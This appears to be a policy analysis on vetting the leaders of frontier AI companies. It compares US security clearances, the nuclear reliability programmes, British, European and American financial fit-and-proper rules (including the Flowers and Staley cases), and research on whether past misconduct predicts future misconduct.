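The process before approval is changing as well. DCSA cut its backlog of initial investigations from just over 290,000 in September 2024 to about 100,000 in January 2026. Some of those cases moved into the queue for the next stage, where about 12,000 completed investigations were waiting for an adjudicator by March. Overbaugh also described automated rules that will give some applicants interim Secret clearances before the full investigation and approve some people in less sensitive posts without a human decision.

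AI now does some of the work of background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a human. The agency's figure of hours applies only to parts of the process. How much the human still decides will depend on what the AI passes up, because an adjudicator who sees only a summary cannot easily notice what the summary left out.

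The Pentagon is also starting to use AI to examine the foreign ties of academics it funds. Experts quoted by Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, warn that software may misunderstand research partnerships and so hide real espionage, unless people make the final judgement. The invented founder's Gulf fund could present a similar problem, especially if it invested through several intermediate companies. Using AI to judge trustworthiness from speech patterns, vocal stress or facial expressions is more doubtful. Critics cited by Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, argue that this has no scientific backing and will compound errors.

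An agency that vetted AI leaders this way would also have to manage a conflict of interest. If it used a model from the founder's own company, or from a fierce competitor, to review a founder's file, the result would be hard to trust whether or not it favoured the founder.

### Daily reliability around nuclear weapons

The two nuclear programmes require a clearance and also check whether the person is fit for duty now. The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers the military's side, including missile crews, bomber pilots, many guards, and people who handle launch codes. The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people who build, move or guard nuclear explosives, or who have access to large quantities of weapons-grade material. Energy officials may refuse to certify someone even over an issue that clearance adjudicators have resolved in that person's favour.

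Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), amended in 2022, a certifying official, usually the person's commander, decides whether to certify a candidate. The official interviews the candidate, reads the personnel file and takes advice from a medical officer who has reviewed the health records. Candidates must be dependable, mentally alert, emotionally stable and technically proficient. They must also show personal integrity, allegiance to the United States and a "positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty." The department's parent instruction, *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, excerpted on the website The President and the Bomb, also requires American citizenship. A similar rule in AI would exclude many leading researchers and some founders.

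The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), as it stood in July 2026, gives doctors and psychologists a larger role. Before certification, a psychologist gives the candidate a written test and a partly structured interview. The interview is repeated every year and the test every three years. Each person also has a yearly medical examination, a review by their supervisor, a management evaluation and a security review, as well as at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test every twelve months. The examiners may not start until the employer has told them what the job involves, so that they can judge how a tremor or a sleep disorder would affect the work. The designated doctor and psychologist must also report their own criminal charges, addictions and relevant illnesses.

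Both programmes treat drugs more strictly than Directive 4 does. A clearance adjudicator would probably excuse the invented founder's LSD use. The Energy programme would keep her out for another two years because it requires five years without hallucinogens. The Defense programme disqualifies anyone who has ever used a drug that could cause flashbacks, so it would exclude her permanently.

Members of both programmes must report concerns about themselves and one another. In the Energy programme, they must immediately tell the medical staff about any condition that requires medication or treatment. If a colleague seems unreliable, they can tell a supervisor, a doctor, a psychologist or a programme manager, so they have someone else to go to if the supervisor is the one behaving oddly.

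The Department of Energy lists thirteen kinds of warning sign for supervisors to report, including deceitful behaviour, recurring financial irresponsibility, uncontrolled anger, and the "appearance of being under unusual stress." The founder described earlier, who waived a safety review while exhausted and fighting off investors, would have shown the last sign. But nearly every other founder would also show it in the week of a major release, so a company would need a narrower test.

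A duty to report illness may also discourage people from seeking treatment. The programmes try to reduce this risk by limiting who learns the details. The Defense programme's medical officer can tell a commander that someone should step aside without revealing, for instance, that the person is recovering from a sexual assault. The Energy programme's psychologists may give their results only to its doctors. Directive 4 instead forbids adjudicators to judge people unfavourably solely because they have had mental health counselling.

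### Stepping aside without blame

A supervisor in the Energy programme who reasonably believes someone is unreliable must take that person off nuclear duties at once, block their access to the material and tell the programme's management within 24 hours. The person receives written notice within five business days. Under the rule, this temporary removal is "an interim, precautionary action", not a finding of unfitness, and removal alone is not a reason to cut the person's pay.

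The Defense programme similarly separates suspension from decertification. A suspension lasts up to three months, and the certifying official can extend it in three-month steps to a year. Decertification means the person no longer meets the standards. The official must give written reasons, a more senior official reviews the decision, and the decision goes on the person's permanent record. One mandatory ground for decertification is that the certifying official has lost confidence in the person's reliability. That ground suits a military commander who is responsible for the weapons, but it would give a civilian regulator too much discretion.

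Each part of the Defense Department must report every February how many people it certified and decertified in the previous calendar year, and a Pentagon office looks for trends. Even if the figures are accurate, a high decertification rate could mean that commanders are vigilant, that they chose people badly, or that a new medical rule disqualified people who posed no danger. The rate also wouldn't measure how many accidents or thefts the programme had prevented.

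For AI companies, temporary removal may be the most useful idea in either programme. A chief executive who is ill, exhausted or under investigation could hand over decisions about releases and model weights for a fortnight while continuing to run the rest of the company. This wouldn't require officials to prove misconduct or the executive to admit it. Keeping the removal free of blame would be difficult, though. A technician's absence attracts little notice, but investors in a listed company would want to know why its chief executive could no longer approve releases, and the share price might fall before anyone had established whether anything was wrong.

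### Who would watch the chief executive

The four questions from the start, about loyalty, integrity, reliability and competence, receive very different amounts of attention in the three systems.

| Question | Security clearance | Defense reliability programme | Energy reliability programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Central: allegiance and foreign ties | Clearance; allegiance; random polygraphs for some posts | Clearance; counter-intelligence evaluation for some posts |
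| Integrity | Candour in the process; lies to employers and officials; crime and deceptive finances | Personal integrity; patterns of dishonesty or rule-breaking | Deceitful behaviour; breaches of safety or security rules |
| Reliability under pressure | Mostly past drinking, drug use and psychological problems | Continual observation; medical screening; drug tests | Yearly medical and psychological reviews; drug and alcohol tests; signs of stress |
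| Competence | Judgement, but not skill at the job | Technical proficiency | Medical and psychological fitness for the tasks; yearly training |

None of these programmes assesses whether a leader makes good decisions about a dangerous technology. The Department of Energy defines reliability as the "ability to adhere to security and safety rules and regulations". That definition works when somebody else has written detailed rules, but frontier AI companies still write many of their own rules, and their leaders can change them.

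The nuclear programmes also require commanders to watch their people frequently and consistently. For anyone they cannot watch routinely, they need a special plan, approved by an officer of at least one-star rank, which may include extra interviews, medical reviews, drug tests and credit checks. Commanders of nuclear units are in the programme too, and someone senior has to certify the officials who certify everyone else. A chief executive has no superior to do this. An independent board chair could do it at some companies, but hardly at one where the chief executive can replace the chair.

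The Security Executive Agent exempts the President, who alone can order a nuclear attack, from the government's vetting system. It also exempts the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and federal judges appointed by the President. These officials hold their positions through elections or constitutional appointments, while the founder of an AI company owes hers to shareholders or her own early stake, so their exemption is not an obvious precedent for exempting her.

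Before managers at the US Department of Energy add a job to the nuclear reliability programme because of the damage its holder could do, they must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the job safe enough to leave out. They must adopt those controls if practicable. An AI company could similarly require two people, neither able to dismiss the other, to approve any transfer of model weights. The chief executive's character would then matter less for that decision, although somebody would still have to stop the chief executive from quietly abolishing the requirement.

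## How financial regulators decide who is fit and proper

British banking regulators routinely assess the heads of banks before and after their appointment, so finance is probably the closest working model for vetting the people who control frontier AI. However, a bank needs a licence to operate, which gives its regulators an advantage that no AI regulator has.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) share the work of vetting, and both must approve a bank's choice of chief executive. The FCA oversees how firms and their staff behave, while the PRA supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

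### The three heads of the test

The FCA's *FIT 1.3 Assessing fitness and propriety*, guidance last updated in September 2026, lists three main considerations: honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness.

To assess honesty and integrity, officials look at criminal convictions, findings by courts and other regulators, dismissals from positions of trust, and whether the person has been candid with regulators in the past. They also consider dishonesty in private life. A conviction alone does not decide the outcome. Under the FCA's *FIT Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (February 2026 edition), officials weigh the seriousness of the offence, how long ago it happened, its relevance to the job, the person's explanation and any evidence of rehabilitation.

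Officials assess reputation alongside honesty, and consider whether a candidate's reputation might harm the firm. But an honest person can have a bad reputation. An AI founder with influential enemies, for example, could do badly on this criterion without having deceived anyone.

Competence means the knowledge, skills and experience for the specific role, and the board as a whole must understand the firm's business. Financial soundness mainly concerns unpaid court debts and bankruptcy. Regulators do not count limited wealth against a candidate. Few AI founders would have difficulty meeting this criterion, though one who had borrowed heavily against their shares might be open to pressure from the lender.

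The fit and proper test does not cover loyalty to the state, and it has no separate criterion for steadiness under pressure. The FCA's guidance mentions health and life events mostly as possible explanations for a past breach.

The FCA considers it impossible to list everything that might matter to a person's fitness. When somebody has broken a rule, officials ask whether they did it knowingly, whether the breach was part of a pattern, how recent it was, whether they show remorse and how likely they are to do it again. Seniority can make a breach more serious. Even a breach of the rule requiring integrity does not automatically make a person unfit.

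### From application to ban

Before a firm applies to the regulator for approval of a candidate, it must satisfy itself that the candidate is fit and proper, which includes checking for convictions where possible and contacting previous employers. The regulator may approve the candidate only if it is also satisfied, so an unresolved doubt counts against the candidate, as it does in a security clearance case.

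References from past employers follow a set form. The hiring firm must ask for references covering the past six years, and a former employer in the industry must disclose any breach of the conduct rules and any finding that the person was unfit. It must disclose serious misconduct however long ago it happened. It must also correct the reference if it later learns something that would have changed it, and may not sign a confidentiality agreement that prevents these disclosures. A founder who has only worked at their own company would have no such references, so an AI regulator would have to question former colleagues and investors instead.

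A senior manager's approval does not expire, but at least once a year the firm must consider whether the regulator would have grounds to withdraw it, and report any it finds. The firm, not the regulator, must certify that less senior staff who could still do significant harm, such as traders and some advisers, are fit and proper. It must renew each certificate every year.

The government now wants to loosen these requirements. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a response to a consultation that drew 58 replies, reports that firms with many certified staff carry out thousands of assessments a year, and that several respondents called the certificate a formality. The Treasury plans to remove yearly recertification from statute and leave the regulators to write their own rules. It also plans to let firms notify regulators of some senior appointments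 instead of seeking approval. A minority of respondents warned that firms might then appoint unsuitable people under internal pressure, for instance from a parent company's headquarters. A founder who can replace the board could apply far more pressure than a headquarters could.

Once in post, people must follow conduct rules that require them to act with integrity, use due skill and care, and be open and cooperative with regulators. Senior managers must also disclose anything a regulator would reasonably expect to be told, even if nobody has asked. Firms must report breaches of the rules.

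The strongest sanction against an individual is a prohibition order, which bars them from some or all roles in the industry. The FCA can make one if it considers a person not fit and proper. The order is meant to protect the public rather than punish, and breaking it is a crime. It covers only regulated financial work, so a person banned from banking could still run an AI company.

Removing someone is harder than keeping them out. A candidate has to satisfy the regulator, but a regulator that wants to ban someone must prove its case if that person challenges the ban in a court called the Upper Tribunal. This difference would matter in AI because the founders are already in charge. A law could make them apply as if they were new, but when Britain introduced its present system for bankers in 2016, most people approved under the old one moved to equivalent roles without another assessment.

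### The old system and Paul Flowers

Before 2016, Britain's "approved persons regime" also required approval before appointment, but it gave regulators little power over people afterwards. A parliamentary commission set up after a series of banking scandals concluded that many senior bankers had operated with very little personal accountability. According to the FCA's (2013) summary of the finding, they "claimed ignorance or hid behind collective decision-making" when things went wrong.

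Few senior bankers faced consequences for the 2008 crisis. A member of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards told the House of Lords that their own research had found one person who had paid a fine and another who had negotiated an agreement not to practise. The speaker blamed poorly defined responsibilities for letting those at the top escape (Parallel Parliament, *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate*, 2013). The UK's Senior Managers Regime therefore requires each senior manager to have a written statement of their responsibilities. It came into force for banks on 7 March 2016, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and later spread to most of the industry.

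The clearest example of the old regime's weakness in screening candidates is Paul Flowers, who chaired the Co-operative Bank from April 2010 to June 2013. He had almost no relevant experience of financial services. The bank nearly collapsed in 2013 after the discovery of a large capital shortfall.

The Treasury Committee's *Project Verde* (2014) includes Clive Adamson's explanation to MPs of Flowers's approval. Adamson had supervised large retail banks at the Financial Services Authority, the predecessor of today's two regulators. Two relatively junior officials interviewed Flowers in 2009, when he became an ordinary director. In 2010 Adamson and two colleagues interviewed him for the chairmanship in a single meeting of an hour to an hour and a half. Adamson said that holding this meeting at all went well beyond what the process required.

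The interviewers knew that Flowers lacked technical knowledge. Adamson agreed with an MP that Flowers knew less about technical matters than any other chair or deputy chair he had seen. Adamson still approved him because the bank had an unruly board of 22 people and needed somebody who could control it. Flowers agreed to appoint two deputies with financial experience and suggested the candidates himself.

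The regulator checked criminal records and regulatory history. It knew about Flowers's 1981 conviction, as IBTimes UK's *FCA Claims Co-op 'Crystal Methodist' Paul Flowers Appointment Was Not a Mistake* reported. But Adamson knew of no evidence that the bank had looked into Flowers's general suitability. He defended the decision as right given the information he had, and said Flowers had been far more articulate in 2010 than in his later appearance before the committee.

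The MPs disagreed, concluding in UK Parliament's *Treasury Committee publishes Project Verde Report* (2014) that Flowers should not have applied, the bank should not have chosen him and the regulator should not have let him take the job. They called the old regime "a narrow box-ticking exercise". They also put by far the most blame for the bank's trouble on its leaders as a group, so a better interview with Flowers might not have saved it.

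Adamson's evidence also shows that refusal rates are a poor measure of how strict a regulator is, because almost every candidate officials were inclined to reject withdrew first. About one in ten applicants for these senior posts withdrew between 2008 and 2011, and one in five over the next three years. Adamson took the increase as a sign that the process had become tougher, which seems plausible, though some people presumably withdrew for other reasons.

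The FCA banned Flowers, the former Co-op Bank chair, from the industry in 2018, nearly five years after he left the bank. It based the ban mainly on his conduct rather than his competence. He had used his work phone to call a premium-rate chat line, and his work email for sexually explicit messages and to discuss illegal drugs, after an earlier warning about misconduct (Northern Financial Review's *FCA bans former Co-op Bank chair from industry* (2018)). He was also convicted of a drugs offence after his time as chair. The regulator had known that he seriously lacked expertise but failed to stop his appointment, and later acted on breaches that phone and email records could prove.

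### The Staley case

The case of Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays from December 2015 until late 2021, is a better guide to how a regulator can prove a lack of integrity. It depended on two statements in a short letter. As the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) stresses, the FCA never alleged that Staley took part in Jeffrey Epstein's sexual offences or knew about them.

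Staley met Epstein around 2000, when Staley ran the private bank at JP Morgan and Epstein was a client. After Epstein's arrest in July 2019 on sex-trafficking charges, newspapers wrote about the connection. On 15 August an FCA director, Jonathan Davidson, called the Barclays chairman, Nigel Higgins, to ask what the bank had done to satisfy itself about Staley's relationship with Epstein.

Robert Hoyt, the bank's chief lawyer, drafted the reply with help from Higgins, and both relied on what Staley had told them. On 6 October Hoyt sent Staley the final draft and asked him to make sure the language was "fair and accurate". They spoke for about five minutes the next day. Staley asked for one small change, to a phrase about the investigation of Epstein, and approved the rest.

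Higgins sent the letter on 8 October 2019. He wrote that Staley had confirmed he "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein, and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015". The FCA accepted this and made no further enquiries.

A month later JP Morgan told the FCA that investigations in the United States had turned up documents about Staley and Epstein. The FCA compelled the bank to hand over more than 1,200 emails and opened an investigation in December. In the emails, Staley described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends (FCA, 2025). The two were still in touch in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment on 28 October 2015.

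The FCA decided in May 2023 that Staley had recklessly approved a misleading letter. It proposed a fine of £1,812,800 and a ban from senior roles. Staley took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which heard all the evidence afresh in March and April 2025.

Staley argued that everyone at Barclays had understood the FCA to be asking only whether he or the bank had known of or been involved in Epstein's crimes. He said the letter answered that question correctly and was never meant to define the friendship. He pointed out that he had not drafted it and that he had asked Hoyt about the words "close relationship". He also maintained that "contact" meant meeting in person.

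The FCA had not kept adequate records of its calls with Higgins, which made this argument harder to answer. Where Higgins and the FCA's director gave different accounts of the calls, the tribunal preferred Higgins's. But it found that Staley needed to describe the relationship accurately even on the narrow reading, because Barclays had to know how close the relationship was to judge whether he might have known about the crimes.

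To decide whether he had been reckless, the tribunal asked

1. what Staley knew, and in particular whether he knew that the statements were inaccurate
2. whether he was aware of a risk that they would mislead the FCA
3. whether taking that risk was unreasonable.

Staley accepted the third point if the FCA could prove the second. In his witness statement he denied that the relationship was close, but under cross-examination he at times called it "very close". The tribunal concluded that he knew both statements at issue were inaccurate and that the risk was obvious to him. He had a clear motive, since the truth would probably have led to an investigation and endangered his career. The tribunal only had to find that this was more likely than not. It did not have to find dishonesty, because recklessness about whether a statement is true can show a lack of integrity.

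On 26 June 2025 the tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to £1,107,306.92. It excluded deferred shares that the FCA had counted as part of Staley's income, because Barclays had by then cancelled them. It kept a 10 per cent addition because regulators had already disciplined him in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter. Staley did not seek permission to appeal in time, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) put the fine and the ban into effect on 23 July. The ban covers senior management and other roles with significant influence at financial firms.

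### What made the case provable

The tribunal accepted that there was no evidence Staley had acted without integrity at any other time in a career of more than 40 years, so a general inquiry into his character would probably have cleared him. The letter gave the FCA a much narrower case to prove. Its exact wording and date were on record, a lawyer had emailed Staley asking him to check the wording, and the regulator had relied on it. Other people's records then showed what Staley had known.

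A regulator of frontier AI could deliberately create similar evidence by asking a chief executive a specific written question about safety testing and requiring a signed answer, much as the clearance questionnaire does. If the answer later looked false, investigators could compare it with test logs and internal messages. Putting the question in writing would also avoid a dispute like the one over what the FCA had asked on the telephone.

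This method can depend on luck. The FCA learned the truth because a different company, under investigation in another country, happened to hold the emails. An AI company usually holds its own test logs, so a regulator would need powers to demand them and a rule against deleting them. The method is also slow. Nearly six years passed between the letter and the ban, and Staley ran Barclays for the first two. A frontier AI company could release several generations of models in that time.

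Judging integrity by whether someone misled the regulator also focuses attention on whatever the regulator happened to ask about. Staley, a bank chief executive who misled the regulator about a friendship, argued that the misleading letter could not have affected investors or the wider market. The tribunal disagreed because such conduct by a bank chief executive can damage confidence in the financial system. But a regulator that wants to know whether an AI founder will keep safety commitments should ask about those commitments, because a lie about a friendship is only indirect evidence.

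### Bank directors in the euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB) also relies on judgement. It assesses the directors of the euro area's largest banks on five criteria: experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and independence of mind, the time they can give to the job, and whether the board as a whole has the knowledge it needs. The Co-operative Bank would have struggled to meet the last criterion, because it had only a few experienced directors and many with little financial background.

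Under the time criterion, a director of a significant bank may generally hold either one executive and two non-executive posts or four non-executive posts, with several posts in one group counting as one. Some technology founders run more than one company, and a similar limit would be easy to apply to them, though it would not measure their honesty.

The ECB has to apply national laws, which differ. In some countries a director has been able to take office before the assessment is finished, although a recent EU directive pushes large banks to apply for approval earlier. The ECB can also approve a director on conditions, such as training or giving up another post.

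### American lists of disqualifying events

American securities law relies much more on lists of disqualifying events. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the body through which brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. A rule known as statutory disqualification prevents people from working for FINRA's member firms after certain events, including any felony conviction in the past ten years, some court injunctions and a bar by a financial regulator. A firm that still wants to employ such a person can apply to FINRA for an exception, usually with a plan for closer supervision.

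The "bad actor" rule covers private sales of shares. American companies commonly raise money under an exemption called Rule 506, which lets them sell shares without registering the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A company loses this exemption if a director, executive officer, promoter or owner of at least 20 per cent of the votes has a listed event on their record. These events include securities-related convictions within the past ten years and some orders by regulators over fraud. The SEC can waive the rule, and a company has a defence if it took reasonable care and could not have known about the event.

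The rule already applies to any AI company that raises money this way, so some people who control frontier AI face a limited check on their past. A company that fails the check loses a convenient way to sell shares, but the rule does not remove anyone from office. The check also does not cover how a person makes decisions about safety.

American law relies on judgement as well as lists. Bank supervisors, for instance, consider the integrity of anyone who wants to buy control of a bank. The two securities rules are useful to compare with the British test because they leave so little to judgement at the first stage. The table shows how all three would probably treat the same facts.

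| Fact about the person | British fit-and-proper test | FINRA list | Bad-actor rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud conviction 12 years ago | Counts, with some allowance for its age | Conviction alone is too old to disqualify | Too old to disqualify |
| Felony drug conviction three years ago | Depends on the circumstances | Disqualifies | Not on the list |
| Good evidence of lying to a regulator, but no formal finding | Can lead to refusal or a ban | Generally no effect until an authority makes a finding | No effect |
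| No knowledge of the industry | Should fail on competence | Not on the list, though many roles require exams | Not on the list |
| Ban by a foreign financial regulator | Counts | Can disqualify | Not on the list |

### Judgement or bright lines

A list of disqualifying events is more predictable than the British test. A founder, an investor or a rival can read the list and quickly tell whether the founder is disqualified, and an official who dislikes the founder cannot add an event to it. Under the British test, a candidate with a mixed record has to guess how officials will weigh it, and the FCA says it does not give a complete account of what matters.

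The British test covers much more, including incompetence, a pattern of small deceptions or a misleading letter that no court has considered. The lists mostly record what some other authority has already done, so a person who has never been investigated passes, however they have behaved. The lists also disqualify people who pose little danger, such as the broker with a drug conviction, which is why both American rules need exceptions.

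People can get round both fixed rules and discretionary tests. Under fixed rules, someone facing a listed penalty can negotiate a settlement that avoids the listed wording, and a shareholder can stay below a threshold by holding 19 per cent of the votes. Under a discretionary test, a weak candidate can withdraw before a formal refusal, as British applicants did, or exercise influence without taking a job that needs approval. Officials who can use their judgement have a better chance of noticing these manoeuvres, but only if they look hard, and they may still approve someone whose main weakness they have seen, as the British regulator did with Flowers in 2010.

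Financial lists draw on decades of convictions, injunctions and regulatory orders, but hardly any authority has yet made formal findings against individuals for misleading people about AI safety. If legislators copied the American model, most of the people who control frontier AI would probably pass at first, and the list would become useful only after a regulator had begun to investigate them and publish its findings.

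## What past conduct predicts

Security clearance adjudicators and bank regulators judge people largely by their records, on the theory that someone who has misbehaved before is more likely to do so again. Economists have tested that theory most thoroughly on American financial advisers, because FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, publishes advisers' employment and disciplinary histories in a database called BrokerCheck.

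*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used this database to follow all of the roughly 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. FINRA sorts the entries in an adviser's file into 23 categories, some of them harmless or unresolved. The paper counted only six as misconduct, including settled customer complaints, final rulings by regulators and departures after allegations. By this measure, 7.28 per cent of advisers had misconduct on their record, and 0.60 per cent received a new misconduct entry in any one year.

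They then compared advisers with and without a record who worked for the same firm, in the same county, in the same year, so differences between strict and lax firms, or between good and bad years, could not explain the result. An earlier offence raised the chance of new misconduct in a given year by 2.4 percentage points. They describe an adviser with a record as five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

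Bad luck cannot explain how many advisers reoffend. The economists could observe advisers for an average of 3.6 years after a first offence. If misconduct struck at random, at a rate of 0.6 per cent a year, about 2 per cent would have offended again in that time (1 − (1 − 0.006)³·⁶). Among currently registered advisers with a record, 27 per cent had a second offence.

The risk fades with time. In the year after an offence, 11 per cent of advisers receive another misconduct entry. The figure falls to about 4 per cent in the fifth year and 1.5 per cent in the ninth, which is still two and a half times the normal rate. Some of the early repeats may be a single case recorded in two calendar years, but that is unlikely nine years later. This gives some support to rules that discount old offences, such as FINRA's ten-year limit on felony convictions, though the figures don't show that ten years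 is the right limit.

Some firms part with advisers who commit misconduct, but others hire them. In the year after an offence, 48 per cent of advisers left their firm, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers. Of those who left after an offence, 44 per cent found another job in the industry within a year, often at a firm that already employed more people with records. The new employer could have read the adviser's record on BrokerCheck, and presumably often did. The rate of misconduct among advisers was also 37 per cent higher at firms where an owner or executive had a record. The data can't show whether these leaders cause misconduct among their advisers or whether lax firms attract both leaders with records and advisers who commit misconduct.

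### Five times as likely, and still unlikely

"Five times as likely" is a relative risk, which compares one group's chance of offending with another's. The absolute risk, meaning the chance itself, is roughly 3 per cent a year for an adviser with a record.

At the rates that Egan and colleagues measured, about 728 of every 10,000 advisers would have a misconduct record. About 22 of those 728 would receive a new misconduct entry in the coming year, and the other 706 would not. About 60 of the 10,000 would receive a new entry that year, so about 38 of them would have started the year with clean records.

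A regulator who expelled all 728 would prevent just over a third of the year's cases, but would remove 32 people who stayed out of trouble that year for each one who did not. Over a whole career the ratio is lower, because more than a quarter of advisers with a record already have at least two offences and others will add a second before they retire, though most have only one.

Relative risk is more useful for deciding whom to watch. An inspector with time to examine 728 files will find far more misconduct by choosing the advisers with records than by choosing at random. Absolute risk matters more when deciding whether to exclude someone, as does the harm that could come from wrongly excluding or wrongly accepting them. An investor loses almost nothing by avoiding an adviser with a 3 per cent annual risk, because there are thousands of others. Nobody has an estimate of the absolute risk for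 AI leaders. If it were also 3 per cent a year, one could argue that this is far too high for somebody who can release a dangerous AI model, and that the company should find another chief executive.

### Deleted complaints, old convictions and company filings

BrokerCheck is incomplete partly because brokers can ask arbitrators to delete, or expunge, allegations from it. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting Misconduct*, identified 6,660 requests between 2007 and 2016, covering about 12 per cent of the allegations that customers and firms had reported. Arbitrators granted 84 per cent of the requests they decided on their merits. Yet brokers with earlier expungements were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, so the arbitrators were deleting information that would have helped investors.

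Deleting a complaint may also make a broker behave worse. Chance determines which arbitrators hear a request, and some are more lenient than others, so two similar brokers can get different results. Honigsberg and Jacob compared such brokers and found that those who won a deletion were more likely to reoffend than those who were refused one. A visible complaint may make customers and employers more careful, or a broker who wins a deletion may learn that complaints can be removed. The finding applies only to borderline requests, which a lenient arbitrator would grant and a strict one would refuse.

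An earlier draft of *Deleting misconduct* reported that failed requests to expunge complaints predicted later misconduct even more strongly than successful ones. This is consistent with the other result if arbitrators tend to refuse the worst brokers and a deletion makes any given broker somewhat riskier. For an AI regulator, the closest equivalent to an expunged complaint is probably a confidential settlement between a founder and a former colleague, which also hides evidence.

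Criminal records from before someone entered the industry are a weaker guide. Law and Mills (2019) found in *Financial Gatekeepers and Investor Protection* that advisers with such records were over 30 per cent more likely to draw customer complaints and commit misconduct later. In an earlier version, which Law presented as *Do Financial Gatekeepers Under-Protect Investors?*, 2.3 per cent of advisers had a criminal record, and their complaints were 63 per cent more likely to involve settlements above $100,000. Even so, a 30 per cent increase would raise a yearly risk of 0.60 per cent to only about 0.8 per cent.

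The main weakness of this result is that the advisers had already passed FINRA's screening for recent felony convictions. Most of the advisers Law and Mills could study must therefore have had older or lesser offences, or an employer willing to vouch for them. A recent fraud conviction might be a much stronger predictor, but the rules keep most people with one out of the data.

Some information other than a person's past conduct also predicts fraud. American investment managers must file disclosures with the SEC that cover earlier legal and regulatory violations, conflicts of interest, and who monitors the firm. Dimmock and Gerken (2012), in *Predicting fraud by investment managers*, used these filings to build a statistical model. An investor who avoided the 5 per cent of firms with the highest predicted risk would have avoided 29 per cent of fraud cases and over 40 per cent of the money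 lost. The other 71 per cent of cases happened at firms the model rated as less risky.

The model scores firms, so it can't show how much any one person's record contributed. That is a weakness for judging individuals, but it may help with AI companies, where few leaders have a regulatory record but a regulator could still ask about conflicts of interest and outside monitoring. Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) revisited the model and found that fraud by rogue employees was easier to predict than fraud by a whole firm, though both were predictable to some degree. This is less encouraging for AI companies, because deception directed by a chief executive would be closer to firm-wide fraud.

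### Executives' conduct outside work

Advisers mostly deal with individual customers, while a chief executive can shape the conduct of a whole company. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, examined whether executives had a record of legal infractions outside work and whether they owned luxury goods, which the researchers took as a sign of low frugality.

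In one study, chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit accounting fraud. Lavish spending did not predict fraud by the executives who did it, but chief executives who spent lavishly ran companies with relatively loose controls. An expensive car might therefore have given a regulator a reason to look at the company's accounts department, but it was not a sign that the executive was dishonest. Like most studies of fraud, this one could count only frauds that had come to light.

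A second group of economists tested whether marital infidelity is correlated with professional misconduct. In 2015, hackers published data on 36 million accounts from Ashley Madison, a website for married people who want affairs. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, matched the site's paying customers to professionals by name and credit card billing address. For three of the settings, they compared people accused or found guilty of misconduct with similar people who had little or no such record. Whether a regulator should use such private information, let alone stolen information, is a separate question from whether it predicts misconduct.

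| People with alleged or proven misconduct | Share who had paid the site | Comparison group | Share who had paid the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 male Chicago police officers | 2.9% | Officers of similar age and experience in the same district | 1.3% |
| 1,319 male financial advisers | 3.3% | Advisers at the same firm in the same county | 1.4% |
| 613 defendants in SEC lawsuits over fraud and similar offences | 4.1% | Financial advisers in the same county | 2.3% |
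| 569 of those defendants | 4.0% | Chief executives and finance chiefs based nearby | 1.8% |

The difference is roughly twofold in each comparison, although the one between SEC defendants and financial advisers is statistically weak. Among advisers with no earlier misconduct, the website's paying customers had more than three times the odds of a first offence. Being a paying customer therefore provided information that was not in the disciplinary file, although it was a weaker predictor than past misconduct.

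For the fourth setting, Griffin and colleagues studied 2,654 chief executives and 2,797 finance chiefs of public companies from 2008 to 2014. They counted a company as having an infraction in any year affected by a shareholders' class action or a restatement of its accounts. The normal infraction rate was 5.6 per cent. It was 5.6 percentage points higher, or about double, at companies whose chief executive or finance chief had paid the website.

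The result held when the economists controlled for executives' legal infractions and for many features of the company. Other senior executives' use of the site had no relation to infractions, which suggests that a company-wide culture of dishonesty does not explain the result. But the calculation is based on only 47 chief executives and 48 finance chiefs. Class actions are accusations, and shareholders may be more willing to sue some companies than others. The economists also could not rule out that companies already inclined to misconduct chose such leaders.

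Even if the link is real, a paid account would be a poor test for misconduct. About 97 per cent of the police officers with misconduct, and a similar share of the advisers, had no paid account. A company led by one of the site's customers had close to a 90 per cent chance of having no infraction in any given year.

### What bar applicants disclosed

The American legal profession probably vets the character of its entrants more systematically than any other. Every state requires applicants to the bar to show good character, and asks them about convictions, debts, driving, employment, addiction and, often, psychiatric treatment. *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry* (Levin, Zozula and Siegelman, 2015) tested whether the answers predicted anything.

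A study compared all 152 lawyers who joined the Connecticut bar between 1989 and 1992 and were disciplined by 2009 with a random sample of lawyers who were never disciplined. The full sample was 1,343 lawyers. Around 2.4 per cent of everyone admitted in those years was disciplined, on average more than ten years after admission. The table draws on Levin's account in *The Folly of Expecting Evil* (2015).

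| On the application | Lawyers later disciplined | Lawyers never disciplined | Estimated effect on the chance of discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquent credit accounts | 23.8% | 7.2% | +2.7 points |
| Suspended driving licence | 13.1% | 5.4% | +0.4 points for each traffic violation |
| Criminal conviction | 5.6% | 2.1% | +1.1 points, not statistically significant |
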